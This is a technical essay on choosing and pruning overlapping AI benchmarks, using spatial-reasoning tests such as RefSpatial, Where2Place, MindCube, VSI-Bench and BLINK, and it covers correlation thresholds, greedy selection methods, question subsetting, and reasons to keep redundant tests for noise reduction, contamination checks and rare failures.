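RefSpatial and Where2Place correlate at 0.86 across 50 models, but the company's claim covers only small models. Of the 51 models in the matrix, 23 have a listed size of 8 billion parameters or less. If the correlation were the same among those 23, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.69 to 0.94. That interval is too narrow, because 12 of the 23 are Qwen models or fine-tunes of them, so their scores are not independent.

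The other tests overlap less. RefSpatial scores explain only 9% of the variance in MindCube scores. VSI-Bench and BLINK scores are uncorrelated, or negatively correlated among models of similar general capability.

Sha and Zhao treat a pair of existing benchmarks as redundant if it correlates above 0.9, and recommend that a new benchmark correlate below 0.7 with every existing one. They derived these rules of thumb from the 22 benchmarks in their study. The pointing pair falls between the two thresholds, and its confidence interval across all 50 models, 0.73 to 0.93, includes the higher one. Noise also lowers correlations, so two short tests of the same skill could correlate below 0.7 merely because they are unreliable. It is reasonable to use the thresholds to choose which pairs to examine, but not to decide which test to delete.

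### Selecting by spread and new information

Navasardyan and Davtyan's selection rule rewards a benchmark for spreading the models out and for adding something that the benchmarks already chosen can't predict:

utility = Gini coefficient × (1 − R²)

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two models' scores, divided by twice the mean score. R² comes from a regression on the chosen benchmarks. The method is greedy, which means that it adds the benchmark with the highest utility at each step and never reconsiders an earlier choice. When Navasardyan and Davtyan applied it to all 12 of their benchmarks, the first five it chose were the company's five:

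| Step | Benchmark | Gini | R² from earlier choices | Utility | Running share of total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% |

Where2Place has the second-highest Gini coefficient of the 12 benchmarks, but it ranks fifth because the first four explain 78% of its variance. Navasardyan and Davtyan stop at those four, which retain 78.5% of the total utility.

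The 78.5% refers only to the method's own utility score, not to how much of the suite's information or model ranking four benchmarks preserve. It also probably understates what the last benchmarks add, because by the final step the regression used 11 predictors and only 27 models, and 11 unrelated predictors would explain about 42% of the variance by chance.

The Gini coefficient also favours hard tests, because it divides by the mean score. Where2Place has a larger standard deviation than RefSpatial (19.8 points against 18.1), but RefSpatial has the higher Gini coefficient because its mean is lower (29.9 against 42.3). MindCube and SAT, a test of reasoning about moving scenes, both have a standard deviation of 11.7, but MindCube has the higher Gini coefficient (0.153 against 0.097) because it is harder.

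Calculating the Gini coefficients from wrong answers instead of right ones would leave every gap between models the same size but put the benchmarks in a very different order. RefSpatial's coefficient would fall from 0.343 to 0.146, while CV-Bench's would rise from 0.039 to 0.174, even though CV-Bench is the easiest benchmark and was chosen last. SAT would be chosen first, with the highest value, 0.212. Some preference for hard benchmarks is deliberate, because Navasardyan and Davtyan wanted to penalise those on which models already score near the maximum. They acknowledge that they did not try another measure of spread.

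Starting the selection from VSI-Bench or BLINK led to the same four benchmarks. Starting from Where2Place, which has the largest standard deviation, led to a set that included both pointing tests but not BLINK. MindCube and VSI-Bench were among the first four every time, so the company can be fairly confident about those two. The case for BLINK over a second pointing test depends on how the company measures spread.

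### Selecting one metric per cluster

Another approach is to cluster metrics by correlation and keep one from each cluster. Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025), in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, tested this on metrics for dimensionality reduction, which projects data with many variables into two or three dimensions so it can be plotted. They made 300 projections of each of 96 datasets, scored them on every metric and averaged the rank correlations between metrics across datasets. They recommend keeping the metric in each cluster that has the highest average correlation with the others.

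The clusters often grouped metrics designed for different purposes. The largest contained mostly metrics that measure whether neighbouring points stay together, but also several designed to measure clusters of points or overall distances.

To evaluate the method, Bae and colleagues drew 200 sets of metrics, picking one at random from each cluster, and measured how consistently the sets ranked the pictures. With five to ten clusters, these rankings were more consistent than those from random sets or sets balanced by intended purpose, but with four clusters there was no significant difference. Consistency doesn't show that a ranking is right. Some gain in consistency is also unsurprising, because sets drawn from the same clusters resemble one another by design.

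The method also discards any metric that forms a cluster by itself, because it may add noise. This rule could be a mistake for the company's suite. BLINK forms its own branch when Navasardyan and Davtyan cluster their benchmarks, and it has 3,807 questions, so the choice of questions doesn't explain why it differs from the others. It makes sense to check whether such a metric is reliable before removing it.

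### Selecting good proxies

If the aim is to save money by predicting the scores that nobody measures, the best benchmarks to run are those that predict many others. Facility location, a method named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, gives each benchmark credit for its closest match among the chosen ones:

coverage = Σ max(rᵢⱼ), summed over all benchmarks j, with the maximum taken over the chosen benchmarks i

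Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, with negative values set to zero. Adding the benchmark that raises coverage most at each step always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. *Coresets Before Score Sets* applied this method to MMLU's 57 subjects and found that four of them explained about 92% of the variance in scores on the others for held-out models. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) also found small subsets of HELM, MMLU and BigBenchLite that preserved the ranking of held-out models.

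Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compared seven selection methods on 11 score matrices. Facility location was never significantly worse than the methods that look for the most informative set, or than simple baselines such as random choice. Its advantage over random choice was largest when only one benchmark was affordable. The table shows the R² for predicting the remaining scores of held-out models:

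| Score matrix | Benchmarks chosen | Facility location | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| MMLU | 5 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (56 tasks for text-embedding models) | 1 | 0.659 | 0.502 |
| MTEB | 5 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| BenchPress (49 benchmarks, 34% of scores known) | 5 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

The last two differences are not significant. On BenchPress, an earlier version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, no method beat random choice because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks. The estimated correlations did not reveal this failure. For a closely related method, they implied an R² of 0.756, but the actual R² on held-out models was −0.085, worse than predicting the average.

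Benchmarks that are good proxies for others can be very different from distinctive ones. Suppose a suite has three near-identical chemistry tests, two tests that correlate only weakly with them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and one test that is unrelated to everything else. Smola shows that facility location picks a chemistry test and then the average, which together give every test except the unrelated one a good proxy. A method that maximises entropy, the joint uncertainty of the chosen scores, picks a chemistry test and then the unrelated test, which predicts none of the others.

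Gupta, Kutlu and colleagues (2019) used the same two ideas to rank 23 metrics for evaluating search engines. In one ranking, they repeatedly added the metric most correlated with those remaining. In the other, they repeatedly removed the metric whose loss left the most entropy. They could predict some popular metrics accurately from two or three others.

Choosing benchmarks by how well they predict other scores is the wrong approach if a claim depends on a test that no other benchmark predicts. To support its claim about comparing images, the company needs BLINK or a similar benchmark, even if BLINK predicts the other scores poorly. Smola recommends starting with any mandatory benchmarks and using the method to choose the rest. In one of Smola's experiments, a selection made without one type of MTEB task predicted scores on that type no better than a random selection did.

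The number of questions in each test can also affect which tests to choose. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With a budget of 1% of all the questions, facility location had an R² of 0.373 when it ignored the subjects' lengths and 0.836 when it took them into account.

#### Selecting by human ratings

If people have rated some of the outputs, evaluators can select the metrics that best predict those ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with fewer than 100 ratings per task, using existing metrics and new criteria for a judge model. On product descriptions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the combined score had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, versus 0.27 for the judge alone. On travel plans, with GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was slightly negative.

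Their method first ranks each metric by its own covariance with the ratings, so two near-copies of a good metric would both rank highly. The method doesn't remove this redundancy. That does little harm when predicting ratings, but it means the number of metrics selected doesn't measure how many separate qualities people care about.

### Testing the selection on later models

A selection of benchmarks has to work for models that don't exist yet. To test this, the company can hold out the newest models, estimate the relations between benchmarks from the older models, and check how well the chosen scores predict the omitted scores. Nine models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's matrix have a 2026 release date, so the company could fit the relation between RefSpatial and Where2Place on the earlier models and predict Where2Place scores for those nine. Nobody appears to have run this test, and with only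 nine models the result would be rough.

Smola ran tests of this kind on several larger matrices. With five chosen benchmarks, facility location gave the best predictions for later models on HELM Lite and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and came close to the best on MTEB. But each result comes from a single split by date. In separate tests, predictions usually got worse when Smola held out an entire family of models. It is still unclear how quickly a selection becomes outdated.

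If the predictions fail, the company should run the omitted tests again before changing its selection. A failure might mean that the skills are no longer correlated, but it might also mean that new models format their answers differently.

### Fewer questions within a benchmark

Shortening a benchmark is a separate problem from choosing metrics that add information. The aim is usually to estimate one total score from fewer questions, so the questions should overlap, and a good subset predicts the total.

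Early methods for language models borrowed item response theory from educational testing. A common version uses the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to single questions. The probability P of a correct answer depends on the model's ability (θ), the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones (a). The information the question gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If a = 2, the information is 1 when P = 0.5 and 0.19 when P = 0.95.

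metabench, a method from 2024, used results from more than 5,000 models to choose informative questions at each level of ability. According to Navasardyan and Davtyan, under 3% of 28,632 questions from six benchmarks were enough to reconstruct the full scores. tinyBenchmarks, from the same year, chose 100 representative questions.

In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed questions that closely resembled others in wording or results, then selected a subset with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best subsets found so far. With 100 questions from GSM8K, the typical error was 1.67 points, compared with 2.43 for metabench and 2.85 for a random subset. The errors were much closer on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, at 1.57, 1.69 and 1.81. On some benchmarks, then, a random subset is nearly as accurate, and it can be chosen without past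 results.

The way a method predicts a total score from the answers can matter as much as its choice of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* selects questions that are informative about the total but overlap little with one another, then predicts the total with a regression that takes account of pairs of questions. The same regression also made older selection methods more accurate. The paper warns against using the chosen questions on models much better or worse than those used to choose them, since such models may pass or fail every question. This is a serious limitation when models improve quickly.

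*Scales++* (2025) tries to avoid this dependence on past models by choosing questions according to the mental skills they require. Its average error was 3.2 points with 0.25% of the questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 2.9 points with 2% of Humanity's Last Exam. Errors this large are acceptable for rough monitoring but not for separating models with similar scores.

#### Estimating redundancy from a model's activations

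*Qwen-Scope* (2026) estimates a benchmark's redundancy without scoring any answers. It uses sparse autoencoders to list the features that each question activates in a Qwen model, then measures how quickly further questions stop adding new ones. A direct measure of redundancy is how well random subsets of a benchmark's questions reproduce its ranking of 26 training checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may explain part of the correlation, but it can't explain all of it because SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy.

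The method can also compare benchmarks. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH does. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite with MATH can safely omit GSM8K. This conclusion is too strong, since 37% of GSM8K's features are missing from MATH and shared features don't guarantee equal performance.

#### Selecting questions for diversity

ED-greedy, a method from Sha and Zhao, builds a diverse set of questions by repeatedly adding the one that most increases effective dimensionality (ED). On BigCodeBench, it chose 50 tasks with an ED of 37.8. But Sha and Zhao's formula gives almost the same value, 37.7, for purely random results from 153 models on 50 tasks. A high ED may therefore mean that the method picked tasks with noisy results. Even so, the chosen tasks preserved much of the full ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85, about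 the same as for tasks chosen by a method based on item response theory.

Sha and Zhao also chose tasks using the weakest 60% of models and tested them on the strongest 40%, which they call the future cohort. With 100 tasks from SWE-bench, the Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.81 for ED-greedy and 0.77 for random choice, so ED-greedy put about 90.5% of model pairs in the right order and random choice about 88.5%. The test splits models by performance instead of date, so it doesn't show how well the tasks would rank models released later. On BFCL, which has an ED of only 1.5, random choice was already close to the best possible.

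### Reasons to keep overlapping metrics

The simplest reason to keep an overlapping test is to reduce noise. Suppose the company's model leads a rival by ten points on both pointing tests. If the two models' errors are independent and their scores are near the average, the lead on Where2Place alone is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. The lead on the mean of the two tests is about 2.4 standard errors. This benefit matters most when the two models' scores are close and the claim depends on the skill being tested. The company should keep both pointing tests and report their mean as one score. A team screening models that differ by 30 points could run only one of the tests.

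A second reason is to detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions. If the model's score on one test jumps while its score on a similar test doesn't, contamination or deliberate training for the test is a possible explanation. The existing pointing tests would catch only extreme cases. If their Pearson correlation is also about 0.86, predictions of Where2Place from RefSpatial typically miss by

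19.8 × √(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 10 points

so a score would have to beat its prediction by about 20 points to stand out. A twin test that follows the same recipe but stays private would be more sensitive. If both versions have 500 questions and the model scores about 60%, the difference between them has a standard error of only 3.1 points.

Overlapping metrics offer little protection against gaming that raises all of them. Bae and colleagues cite work by Machado and colleagues in which images optimised to exploit quality metrics also got inflated scores on correlated metrics. Keeping a private version of a benchmark is most valuable when the benchmark is public and developers have a reason to train for it, and matters less when the test has never been shared outside the company.

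Rare failures are a stronger reason to keep extra tests, because they hardly affect correlations. If a model makes a dangerous pointing error on one task in 200, a test of 100 representative tasks has a 61% chance of missing it. Running both pointing tests, which have 300 questions in total, would cut that chance to 22%. When a single failure could injure someone, evaluators should keep every relevant test case and report the number of failures, even if the tests' overall scores correlate at 0.99.

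Tests that correlate today may stop correlating once developers train for one of them. If a leaderboard keeps RefSpatial and drops Where2Place, developers have a reason to train for RefSpatial alone. Smola warns that pruning could lead developers to overfit the remaining benchmarks, and recommends running the full suite periodically and making some benchmarks mandatory.

This risk is greatest when the scores influence what developers do, and smaller when a researcher tracks checkpoints of one training run without using the scores to change the training. *Qwen-Scope* recommends exploiting redundancy mainly for this kind of quick comparison during development, and accepts that overlap can be desirable for reducing variance or covering a field thoroughly.

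### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge how much evidence a suite provides. For the company's suite, they would look like this:

- The formula for each metric, including any metric that the others determine. The average of the five benchmarks is one.
- Any shared data, model runs, scoring programs or judge models. Both pointing tests use the same method for scoring coordinates.
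- The full correlation matrix, with signs, confidence intervals and the number of models behind each value.
- The model population, including how the evaluators chose the models, which ones are related and which scores are missing. The company's claim covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, and 12 of the 23 available are Qwen models or fine-tunes of them.
- Every metric that the evaluators dropped or merged, with its scores and the reason. The company merges RefSpatial and Where2Place into one pointing score and publishes both original scores.
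- The number of separate findings claimed. The company claims two, better pointing and better understanding of scenes, and supports the second with three tests that overlap little.
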